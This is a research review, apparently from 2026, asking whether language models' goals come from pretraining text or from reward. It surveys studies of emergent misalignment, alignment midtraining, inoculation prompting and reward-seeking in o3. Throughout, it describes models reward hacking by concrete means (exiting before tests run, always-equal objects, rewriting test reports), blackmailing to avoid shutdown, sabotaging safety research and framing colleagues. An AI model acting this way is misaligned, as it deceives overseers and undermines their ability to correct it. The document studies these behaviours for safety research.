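Vetter and colleagues' models had learned the same villain and consultant characters before they were fine-tuned on either harmful or harmless advice, so the fine-tuning data explains why one version became malicious and the other didn't. But 6,000 pieces of insecure code could not have taught GPT-4o the idea of enslaving humanity, which must have come from earlier training. The evidence supports the view that earlier training supplied the traits and concepts, and later training determined which of them would govern the assistant's behavior.

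This evidence is weaker support for claims about goals in the stronger sense of aims that a model pursues over time. Most of these tests record a model's replies to questions. Wang and colleagues describe the character behind the toxic persona feature as comically evil, but a model can reply like a villain without having a plan.

The division also doesn't mean that every bad habit comes with a bad character. If the coding model's test-editing drew on a dishonest character, we would expect the model to start lying about other things too. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to hack from reward alone. The model sometimes found new hacks in unfamiliar environments, but its character otherwise seemed to change very little.

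## Changing what a model reads and changing what it is rewarded for

The most direct way to find out whether a tendency comes from training text or from reward is to change one and keep the other the same. Several groups tried this in 2026. Some added documents about AI to a model's training text, then gave every version the same later training. OpenAI instead started from one checkpoint and changed what reinforcement learning rewarded.

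### Documents about well-behaved AI

A lot of writing on the internet describes AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model that learns from this writing how AIs behave, and is then told in its prompt that it is an AI, might behave the same way. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea, which they call self-fulfilling misalignment, by training language models from scratch.

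Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and read 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. One model read the ordinary mixture, and another read a version with most of the text about AI filtered out. Two more read the ordinary mixture plus generated documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

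The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions with two possible actions each. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can give it either the developers' goals or its own. The generated documents covered scenarios like those in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents. These are the shares of bad choices before any fine-tuning:

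| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and it extended to questions they didn't cover. The documents about badly behaved AI had a small effect that didn't extend to other questions, perhaps because the web already contains plenty of such stories.

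All four models then went through supervised fine-tuning on about two million conversations, followed by preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model now made the bad choice 34% of the time and the model trained with the well-behaved examples did so 9% of the time, so most of the gap remained. But neither stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the safety examples mostly concerned users asking for toxic or dangerous material rather than AIs seeking power. We can't tell from this result whether the gap would remain after a long run of reinforcement learning, or even after later training aimed at the same behavior.

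After the same fine-tuning, the model that had read extra stories about badly behaved AI made *fewer* bad choices than the ordinary model, which is hard to explain if models simply inherit their behavior from pretraining. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more of a bad behavior may make it easier for later training to target. If that's right, what a model reads affects how it responds to later training as well as how it behaves beforehand.

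Adding the documents lowered average scores on seven benchmarks from 49% to 45%, or to 47% when the researchers added them only near the end. Adding them in the last 1% of base-model training worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After fine-tuning, the model made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2%. Pretraining is expensive, so the researchers trained each version only once.

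The models were also too weak for realistic tests in which an AI uses tools over many steps. A model's choice between two described actions mainly shows what it expects an AI assistant to do. This expectation is related to having a goal, but a model could have it without acting on it while carrying out a task.

### Where the effect fades

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same documents on a much more capable model, about the size of the reasoning model o4-mini. OpenAI trained one version of the model on about 340 million tokens of the documents about well-behaved AI, one on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and one on neither. All three then received supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the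 effect of the documents.

On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In ordinary conversations, the two models that had read documents mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model that had read none. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model that had read about badly behaved AI did better than the one that had read about well-behaved AI. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

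OpenAI concluded that, outside the questions closest to the documents, additional reinforcement learning affected behavior more than the documents did. This does not show that reinforcement learning erased what the models had read, because the gap on the original questions remained after the same training. How closely the test questions resemble the documents seems to matter too. OpenAI also used far less text than Tice and colleagues and added it only after pretraining.

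The documents also don't protect a model from emergent misalignment, as Tice and colleagues found when they fine-tuned their models on risky advice. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that models of the same size gave misaligned answers 6.6% to 7.3% of the time, whether or not they had been pretrained on billions of tokens of good examples. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during fine-tuning to show the bad trait, reduced this to 0.2–0.3%. Kyle O'Brien, one of the researchers on the original study, still thinks self-fulfilling misalignment is real but is unsure whether it is the most important risk.

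### Reading about quarantine

Geodesic, whose researchers led the original study, now accepts that the method is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" for models that go through a company's full training. It says that extended reinforcement learning is probably a cause of misalignment in the most advanced models, and that the bad habits it produces may be hard to remove. The group therefore works on the model before reinforcement learning begins, using midtraining and early fine-tuning to prepare it. One aim is a model that never tries misaligned reasoning, so that there is none for reinforcement learning to reward. Geodesic's mathematical model of reinforcement learning came out of the same program.

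*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) reports the program's most relevant experiment so far. The researchers invented a word for a "quarantine" mode and trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens about it. The documents described AIs that misbehave in this mode, so that researchers can study them, and behave well everywhere else. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model only for giving dangerous advice, while a prompt placed it in quarantine mode. Finally, they removed the invented word from the prompt and tested the model again.

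Without the documents or any other protection, the reward raised the model's misbehavior nearly to the maximum the tests could measure, on subjects well beyond the advice it had practiced. With the most varied set of documents, misbehavior outside quarantine mode stayed close to zero in every run, although the model still learned to give dangerous advice in quarantine mode.

To test whether the unusual prompt caused the result, the researchers had other copies read documents in which the same invented word made an AI talk constantly about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge. These copies got the same kind of prompt and the same reward, but their misbehavior often spread outside the mode. So what the models had read about the word changed how far the effect of the reward spread.

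However, the method is fragile. Narrower sets of documents about misbehavior each failed in at least one run. In a supervised fine-tuning version of the experiment, the settings that worked for the 120-billion-parameter model did little for a smaller model and had mixed effects on a larger one. Using six times as many documents made the results worse. Putting the ordinary English word "quarantine" in the prompt raised misbehavior on unfamiliar tests from 17% to 37%. Simple inoculation prompting generally worked at least as well, so the experiment is more useful as evidence about where tendencies come from than as a safety method.

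### When the training examples leave the motive open

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which two motives can produce the same behavior. A model acts as a dispatcher who assigns crews to trading voyages in a fictional world. It can follow a charter that ranks crews by their qualifications and how much work they have recently had, or it can hire the cheapest crew. The researchers trained one copy of a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another copy on text about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then fine-tuned both copies on 8,192 examples in which the two motives lead to the same choice.

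When the two motives conflicted in the researchers' tests, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second maximized profit 92% of the time. Their fine-tuning was identical, so the difference came from what they had read. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) also found that models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values depending on the documents they read beforehand.

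Baines and colleagues then changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that the correct choice went against the charter. The first model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%. As with the insecure code, we'd expect a large effect if each example counts as evidence about the motive behind it, because 164 examples can then outweigh even a strong prior. The reverse change had a weaker effect, cutting the second model's rate of maximizing profit from 92% to 46%.

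The model that had mostly stopped following the charter could still state its rules correctly in conversation, and it endorsed the charter about as often as before. This is a problem for any study that measures a model's goals by asking the model about them, because its stated motive can stay the same while its choices change.

The researchers also replaced the supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in a different, smaller model. Reading about the charter raised charter-following over a control model by 34 percentage points with supervised examples, but by only 8 points with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning. In the latter case, both models mostly chose profit. Versions that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then hired the cheapest crew.

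Reward can't have directly favored profit here, since acting on either motive earned the maximum score on the training tasks. The added documents favored the charter, so the models' preference for profit must have come from somewhere else, such as older pretraining text about business or the fact that comparing prices is easier than applying the charter's rules. The prior therefore includes much more than the documents a researcher has just added.

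### How Anthropic uses these documents

Anthropic has used this kind of training in every production Claude model since Claude Opus 4.5. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how it began, after Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered three explanations. The safety training might have rewarded such behavior by mistake, other training might have generalized badly, or the safety training might not have covered this kind of situation, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories.

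They settled on the third. Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, while the tests gave the model tools and let it act on its own. In a related test of research sabotage, Claude misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a different name, as if some of its training applied only to the character called Claude.

A weaker piece of evidence is that behavior improved during reinforcement learning even in a model without special documents. Kutasov and colleagues conclude from this that the reward wasn't to blame, but that run used only tasks that target harmlessness, so it can't rule out a contribution from training on other tasks.

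To change the model's expectations, the researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated documents that state or imply a claim in order to change its beliefs. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. Others were stories about AIs that behave admirably, none of which were written to resemble the blackmail test. Training on a large set of both kinds of document reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

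They also tried supervised training on examples of an AI refusing to do wrong in situations much like the tests, which lowered misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included thoughtful reasoning about values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set brought it to about 1%. A much smaller set, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, did equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on that set also did better on a broader assessment. Teaching the model why an action is wrong apparently generalized further than just teaching it to avoid the action.

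The benefits lasted through reinforcement learning, and the models that started out better were still better at the end. But the training rewarded harmlessness, so it favored behavior the models already tended toward. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

### Rewarding honesty and caution

In June 2026 OpenAI published *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, in which Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues changed the reward. They wrote out fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and care about irreversible risks. They generated conversations that put each trait under pressure in twelve fields, such as medicine, law and engineering. In one, a user writing about a diet supplement asks whether a study the assistant cited earlier is real, and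 a good answer withdraws the claim. Each conversation came with criteria for grading the response.

Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models from the same checkpoint with the same amount of computation. One received OpenAI's standard mix of reinforcement learning tasks. For the other, they replaced 5% of the mix with the new conversations and rewarded the traits. They did not use synthetic documents to prepare the model for this training.

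On new conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model had an average trait score of 0.607, compared with 0.406 for the standard model. It also did better on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and benefit to users, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse on three tests. The average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points, on the 16 tests based on data from real ChatGPT use.

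A version trained only on health conversations improved on 17 of 19 tests, which included tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming problems rose from 0.14 to 0.40, where 1 would mean never cheating. Rewarding honesty about medicine can therefore reduce cheating in code, though far from completely. A version trained without any health or science conversations still improved on tests of medical advice.

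The researchers then kept the 5% of new conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model rewarded for the traits had improved on seven. Both models started from the same checkpoint and were trained on the same conversations, so the improvement came from rewarding the traits.

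Some of the gain came from greater caution. Refusals rose from 13% to 24% on the safety tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. But when the researchers compared only cases where both models answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

They also tried to push the models toward bad behavior with a prompt asking for misleading medical advice. The standard model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144. The trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336, less than half as much. Both models responded about equally to a prompt asking for careful advice, so the training hadn't just made the model ignore prompts.

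The researchers also fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. On a general misalignment test, the score fell by 0.36 for a model that had received no reinforcement learning and by 0.08 for the trait-trained model. This comparison can't show that the traits caused the smaller drop, because only the trait-trained model had received any reinforcement learning. The researchers acknowledge that a long run of ordinary reinforcement learning might have had a similar effect.

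### If only one of them mattered

If a model's goals came wholly from its prior, two models trained from the same checkpoint should end up with the same tendencies whatever the reward, though they might differ in skill or in how well they hide their goals. Rewarding the traits and rewarding general helpfulness should then have given similar results on OpenAI's tests of deception and misalignment, but the results differed. The study measured only behavior, so it can't rule out that the deeper goals stayed the same, but that claim needs other evidence.

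If goals came wholly from reward, models that had read different things should end up alike after the same reinforcement learning. OpenAI's tests of models working as agents roughly fit this prediction. The quarantine experiment doesn't, because models with the same reward and the same invented word in their prompts behaved differently depending on what they had read about the word.

The quarantine reward never covered behavior outside the special mode, so it left that behavior open, as a defender of the reward-only view could point out. But every deployed model is in a similar position, because it is trained in a limited range of situations and then used in others. Where reward doesn't distinguish between two tendencies, the prior can still determine which one the model shows, even if reward has a very strong effect elsewhere.

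The amount of training probably matters too, since a difference in reward should have more effect the longer training continues. OpenAI's experiment came closest to a company's full reasoning training of those that varied what models read, and its documents had the smallest effect. The large differences Tice and colleagues measured after light fine-tuning may not persist through much heavier training.

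The trait study also doesn't show what reward could do without a suitable prior. OpenAI's model had already learned from human writing what it means to retract a false claim or plan for a risk. Even the standard model scored 0.406 on the traits. Training on health conversations could hardly have reduced cheating in code unless the model already had something that connected the two, such as a general concept of honesty or a character who is honest about everything. Jagadeesh and colleagues lean toward the persona selection model and suggest that reinforcement learning can entrench a character. Their explanation remains a hypothesis because they didn't look inside the model for such a character.

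None of these studies varied both the documents about AI and the traits that reward favored. In the formula for training with a penalty, the effects of the documents and the reward on a tendency's log-odds would add up. But some models trained on documents about badly behaved AI later behaved better than expected, which suggests that the two effects don't just add up in practice.

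## Reward hacking that spreads into wider misbehavior

When a model learns to cheat on programming tasks, for example by editing its tests, it can also start to misbehave in situations unrelated to programming. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic report this result for models trained with reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). This resembles emergent misalignment from insecure code, except that the models produced the bad examples themselves and got full marks on the tests.

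### Cheating in Anthropic's training environments

The programming tasks came from Anthropic's own production training. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover hacks unaided. MacDiarmid and colleagues therefore told the model about the hacks, either by training it on synthetic documents about them or by describing them in its prompt. Golechha, Black and Bloom list three hacks in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026): reporting success and ending the program before the tests run, returning an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, and changing the test report so that every test appears to pass.

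After learning to hack, the models misbehaved on unrelated tests, sometimes pretending to go along with their training, sabotaging safety research or cooperating with people who had malicious aims. Training on documents about the hacks had not alone raised the overall misalignment score of Anthropic's model, Golechha and colleagues report. Jose and Stastny (2026) add in *Shallow Beliefs* that this result depended on using a particular set of documents and diluting it to 1% of the training mixture.

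Jose and Stastny also ran a smaller version of the experiment. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The prompt described ways to cheat. They measured misbehavior with an automated auditor and two scenarios, one where the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system and one where it could frame a colleague. Misbehavior rose as hacking increased sharply, and the runs that learned to hack ended up cheating in nearly every attempt. Misbehavior did not rise this way in runs that never learned to hack.

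### Weaker effects in other models

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to repeat the result with open models, because outside researchers don't have Claude's weights or Anthropic's training environments. They trained two OLMo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models on programming-contest problems. When the prompt described the hacks and told the models not to use them, all four learned to hack in most settings. When knowledge of the hacks came only from about 70,000 documents, only the two OLMo models learned to hack.

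The wider misbehavior was much less consistent. The highest reported overall misalignment score was 14.8%, for a small OLMo model that had both the documents and the prompt. In a document-only run, another copy of this model framed a colleague 65% of the time but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of the standard open-ended questions. Some of the increase may not have come from hacking, because an OLMo model trained in the same way with the loopholes closed also drifted slightly toward misbehavior. One GPT-OSS model became significantly less misaligned after it learned to hack.

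A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model also seemed to change how models behaved. They still hacked, but before doing so they more often wrote reasoning about solving the problem honestly, and they misbehaved less in other ways. Golechha and colleagues suggest that these models had memorized the hacks, but they compared too few runs to be sure.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov left out both the documents and the hints. They trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 in a wider range of programming environments, which were meant to prevent any single trick from working everywhere. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before hacking, and it learned to replace the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success. But both models scored close to zero on Anthropic's misalignment tests, except for one test that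 Kimi sometimes failed even before training.

Supervised fine-tuning on bad examples made both models broadly misaligned, so an inability to become misaligned doesn't explain this result. Yudelson and Ivanov consider several other explanations. A model that meets many different hacks may learn a collection of tricks without coming to treat cheating as part of its character. The documents and prompts in the other experiments may also have taught models to think of "reward hacking" as a single trait with bad associations. Third, the training may have been too short or poorly tuned.

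A comment on the post quotes a similar report from OpenAI, which says that the reasoning of one of its own models never took on a villainous persona during misaligned actions. Another commenter says that several groups privately tried to produce emergent misalignment by rewarding hacks, failed, and did not publish the results. If so, the published record makes the effect look more reliable than it is.

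### Knowledge, frequency and the link to malice

In Anthropic's experiment, the knowledge of particular hacks came largely from the documents or the prompt. Golechha and colleagues measured this knowledge separately from behavior. After reading the documents, models mentioned the hacks in 25–30% of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0–7% before. But without a hint or encouragement in the prompt, the models hardly ever used the hacks until reinforcement learning began. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that fine-tuning on examples of exploits mostly made models better at finding exploits they could already find when asked, though a few exploits appeared only after training.

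Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, show that reward determined how common hacking became in two small models that could rewrite the function that tested their programs. Nobody told the models to do this, but many of their attempts included it from the first training step. Most of these early hacks failed because the models wrote new tests that their own programs couldn't pass. After about ten steps, the models largely went back to solving the problems honestly. Around step 25 they returned to hacking, this time replacing the tests with lines that only printed a message, and hacking soon dominated.

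Whether the two models returned to hacking depended partly on how much reward they earned from honest work. On easier problems, one model kept working honestly and never returned to hacking. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, both models returned to hacking sooner. This fits the earlier calculations of selective advantage. Reward may also make hacking harder to remove. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that, in several cases, exploits learned through reinforcement learning persisted more than the same exploits copied through supervised fine-tuning.

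If a model that cheats on tests also frames a colleague, the link between the two behaviors probably comes from pretraining. The tests never rewarded framing anyone, and the standard documents in Anthropic's experiment neither emphasized nor played down a connection between hacking and misalignment. But stories and news reports contain many people who cheat in one part of their lives and lie in another, and discussions of AI often treat reward hacking as a sign of a dangerous system.

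This is an argument by elimination, so it is weaker than a direct test. In the document version of the experiment, the only other training before reinforcement learning was a short stage on programming transcripts, so the link has few other possible sources. Later training could still strengthen or weaken the link in other models. Golechha and colleagues suggest that open models may associate hacking with immorality less strongly than Claude does, or may have a weaker sense of themselves as the one doing the hacking.

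### Telling the model that the hack is acceptable

Inoculation prompting, in which researchers request or permit the bad behavior in the training prompt, provides better evidence about the link. Two papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* introduced it in October 2025, one by Tan and colleagues and the other by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues. MacDiarmid and colleagues tried it with reinforcement learning. When they told models in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable, the models still learned to hack, but this mostly didn't lead to wider misbehavior.

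Jose and Stastny found the same with Llama. One of their training prompts included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." By the end of training, models given such prompts hacked as much as the others but scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to hack.

The same action earned the same reward in both conditions. If rewarding a model for cheating were enough to make it malicious, adding a sentence to the prompt shouldn't have prevented that. The added sentence seems to matter because a model that cheats with permission no longer resembles a dishonest character.

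*Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs* (2026) explains this with the persona selection model. Suppose that, before it starts hacking, the model is 98.9% likely to act as a good assistant, 1% likely to act as a malicious one and 0.1% likely to act as an assistant that hacks its training tasks but is otherwise good. Suppose also that the good assistant hacks in 1% of attempts and the other two in 50%. If training treats each hack as evidence about the character, two hacks change the shares as follows:

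| Situation | Good | Malicious | Good but hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special prompt | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Prompt makes all three equally likely to hack | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| No prompt, but "good but hacks" starts at 10% and "good" at 89% | 0.3% | 9% | 91% |

In the first row, the malicious character ends up most likely because it started out ten times as common as the harmless hacker. The prompt in the second row prevents this by making the hacks uninformative about the model's character. The third row shows the essay's own proposal to add text about good AIs that hack, so that the harmless explanation starts out more likely.

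The same reasoning predicts that *forbidding* the hack should increase misalignment, since a model that hacks anyway must be disobedient. MacDiarmid and colleagues found this, according to Arun Jose's January 2026 follow-up, *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*. Models told not to hack took longer to learn to hack but became more misaligned. But Jose couldn't reproduce this with supervised fine-tuning, and Yudelson and Ivanov couldn't with reinforcement learning, even using a prompt that called hacking profoundly unsafe.

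Tan and colleagues offer another explanation. If the prompt already makes a behavior likely, training puts less pressure on the model to change in ways that affect other situations. In one of their tests, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said that the model always speaks Spanish, the model learned to use capitals in other situations but still answered in English. Both explanations depend on what the model already associates with the prompt, but only the earlier one requires a malicious character.

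### When the prompt works only as a trigger

A less interesting explanation is that the model learns to misbehave when it sees the training prompt. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) shows that even a fixed, arbitrary prompt can keep a learned trait from appearing when that prompt is absent. A comment under a post by Mallen describes an experiment in which a random string worked about as well as a meaningful prompt. When the prompt was present, the model was more misaligned than one trained on the same bad data without any prompt.

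The idea that the prompt is only a trigger can't explain all of the evidence. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that prompts naming the bad trait protected more than placebo prompts did, and that some protection remained when the prompt was present during testing. If the prompt were only a trigger, its presence should have brought the misbehavior back. The prompt's meaning also mattered in the quarantine experiments by O'Brien and colleagues.

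Inoculation also leaves a good deal of misbehavior behind. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested inoculated models that looked well behaved on ordinary questions. Innocent prompts with the same form as the training prompt, or prompts with the opposite meaning, could make them misbehave. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You are evil" easily brought the bad behavior back. In their insecure-code experiment, even "You write secure code" brought it back to some extent.

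Dubiński and colleagues found less of this hidden misbehavior, though still some, when models trained on their own outputs, as in reinforcement learning, or on examples that included reasoning. Mallen suggests that a model's own attempts may help because if an honest model hacks while reading a prompt that permits it, the prompt is probably the reason, so training will strengthen the connection between the prompt and the hacking. In supervised fine-tuning, somebody else wrote the hack, and the prompt has to describe it closely enough to explain it. Jose found that a simple request to reward hack didn't work for subtle, realistic examples, and he had to use a long prompt adapted from the one that generated them.

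Inoculation also doesn't eliminate the hacking itself. According to Kohonen, Anthropic's inoculated model still hacked almost half the time when a later prompt told it not to, and the inoculation prompt had led it to discover hacking sooner. Golechha and colleagues tried six training prompts on a small OLMo model and saw no clear benefit from inoculation. On two of their tests, the models that misbehaved most had been trained with inoculation prompts, but there was little misalignment to prevent.

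### The documents that failed to help

Jose and Stastny then tried to change the association before reinforcement learning, much as in the third row of the table. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents, or 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior because it helps developers find and fix flaws. They mixed these with an equal amount of ordinary text.

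The model seemed to accept the idea. It described hacking more favorably, defended this view in debates and against hostile prompts, and applied it in related tasks. It also rated its own hacks less harshly than the original model did. But after the same reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. On a combined misalignment scale, the four runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, and the five without them scored 0.25 to 0.36.

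The documents also made the model learn to hack faster, but extra practice at hacking probably doesn't explain the difference in misbehavior. Learning stops once every attempt earns the same reward, and misbehavior stayed flat after hacking reached its maximum. Part of the difference existed before reinforcement learning, mostly in the blackmail test, but a difference remained when the researchers left that test out. They suggest that the documents strengthened the connection between hacking and misalignment even while arguing against it. Inoculation prompts still reduced the spread from hacking to other misbehavior in this model, although one of them worked unreliably.

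To test whether documents of this kind could change how the effects of reward spread to other behavior, the researchers trained another copy of Llama on about 19,000 documents claiming that reward hackers prefer consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. This association was new, because reward hacking hadn't made the original Llama more consequentialist. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on these documents gave consequentialist reasons much more often. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning had much effect alone.

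Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add an association more easily than override one. The quarantine experiment fits this conclusion, since O'Brien and colleagues gave meaning to a word that had none, but their method also differed in other ways. They trained all of a base model's parameters, whereas Jose and Stastny trained a small set of added parameters in a model that was already an assistant. O'Brien and colleagues also put the new word in the prompt during reinforcement learning, while Jose and Stastny relied on the documents alone.

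The failure is therefore stronger evidence against this way of changing the prior, at this scale and in this model, than against inheritance. Pretraining uses hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens, so an association formed there could easily survive 200 million tokens of contrary text. The failure does count against the simple version of the persona calculation, in which making a model say that good AIs can hack should also make the harmless character more likely. Changing what a model says about hacking evidently doesn't always change what it learns from being rewarded for it.

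The inheritance claim could become impossible to test, though. If documents that change the outcome count as evidence that text shapes it, and documents that fail to change it count as evidence that older text was stronger, no result would count against the claim. A better test would be to pretrain one model on text in which cheaters are otherwise decent and another on ordinary text, then reward both for the same hacks. If misbehavior spread equally in both, the link between hacking and wider misbehavior would have to come from something other than the descriptions of cheaters in the pretraining text.

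### Stable concepts and changing behavior

Examining a model's activations might show whether reward creates new ideas about cheating or uses existing ones. Wu and Tang looked for three concepts in their two small models: taking shortcuts, deceiving an evaluator and being aware of evaluation. For each concept, they wrote 80 pairs of sentences about subjects other than programming, and the sentences in each pair differed as far as possible only in the concept. They calculated a direction, $d$, for each concept from the average difference in activations across 60 pairs, much as in the earlier work on "evil" characters. With each direction, they could identify which sentence expressed the concept in all 20 remaining pairs.

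Wu and Tang calculated the three directions separately for the starting model, a model trained without access to the tests, and a model trained with access. In both trained models, each direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the same direction in the starting model, where 1 means identical.

As hacking became more common, the hacking model's attempts activated the shortcut direction $d$ substantially more strongly on average, while $d$ itself stayed almost fixed. The strength is the projection $s = h \cdot d$, where $h$ is the activation during an attempt. In the model without access to the tests, $s$ showed no trend. The projection also separated hacks from other attempts almost perfectly, scoring 97 on a scale where 50 is chance. Directions for unrelated qualities, such as formality, scored between 51 and 57.

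This supports the idea that reward made the model draw more often on a concept it already had, but it doesn't show that the model's goals stayed the same. The concepts were equally stable in the model that learned to hack and the one that couldn't, so their stability doesn't distinguish the two. An accountant who starts stealing may have the same concept of theft as before. To identify a goal, researchers would need to know how the concept affects the model's choices, which comparing directions doesn't measure. Like the earlier comparisons of features, this method would also miss new concepts.

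The deception direction tracked hacking more weakly and less consistently than the shortcut direction. Wu and Tang take this to mean that their models represented hacking mainly as an opportunistic shortcut. That could help explain why some models learn to cheat without becoming malicious, but Wu and Tang didn't test theirs for wider misbehavior. Repeating the measurement on Jose and Stastny's models, with and without an inoculation prompt, would show whether misbehavior spreads when hacking also involves the deception direction.

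## The growth of reward-seeking during the training of OpenAI's o3

A coding model that edits its tests may have learned a habit that applies only to test files. It may instead have learned to work out what its grader rewards and then do that, which could affect its behavior in tasks without test files. This broader tendency is called reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, found that it grew while OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3. Their study is the strongest case so far that reward shapes what a model pursues.

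### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because graders mostly reward what developers want, and when they do, a model trying to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one trying to do what the developer wants. To tell them apart, researchers can change what a model believes about the grader and see whether its behavior changes.

The simplest test would state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may recognize that it is being tested. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward it for doing so. A reward-seeking model can therefore pass a test of reward-seeking because it expects to be rewarded for passing. The beliefs in the study were also false and often odd (for example, that OpenAI's leadership insisted on a style of loop), so a model that read them in a prompt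 might not believe them.

The researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning instead. For a harmless choice in Python, such as building a list with a for-loop or with a more compact expression, the list comprehension, the procedure was as follows:

1. Train one copy of a checkpoint on documents in which the grader favors comprehensions and users favor loops.
2. Train another copy on documents in which the grader favors loops and users favor comprehensions.
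3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they write comprehensions.

If the first copy writes comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that followed users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both users and the grader would have a gap of zero.

Each copy was trained on about 9,200 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, that described what the grader and the users preferred. None of the documents showed an AI acting on those preferences, because the model might then have imitated that behavior.

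The two sets of preferences have to conflict because models infer one party's preferences from another's. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read in the documents that a European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions. A model that wanted to help users could likewise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards, and would look like a reward-seeker. It can no longer draw that inference when the documents describe users as wanting the opposite.

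For averages over many tasks, the researchers measured the gap in log-odds:

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here $p$ is the share of programs in a given style among those written by the copy that believes the grader prefers that style, and $q$ is the same share for the other copy. A model that already uses a style 95% of the time can increase its use by at most 5 percentage points, and log-odds account for this limit.

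The researchers first tested the method on three copies of the open model GPT-OSS-120B, which they had fine-tuned to please different parties: one the grader, one users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, however, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The original model had favored the grader, and fine-tuning had moved the copy toward users without fully reversing that preference. The method therefore seems better at detecting a change between two versions of a model than at showing which party a single version tries to please.

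### Four checkpoints from one run

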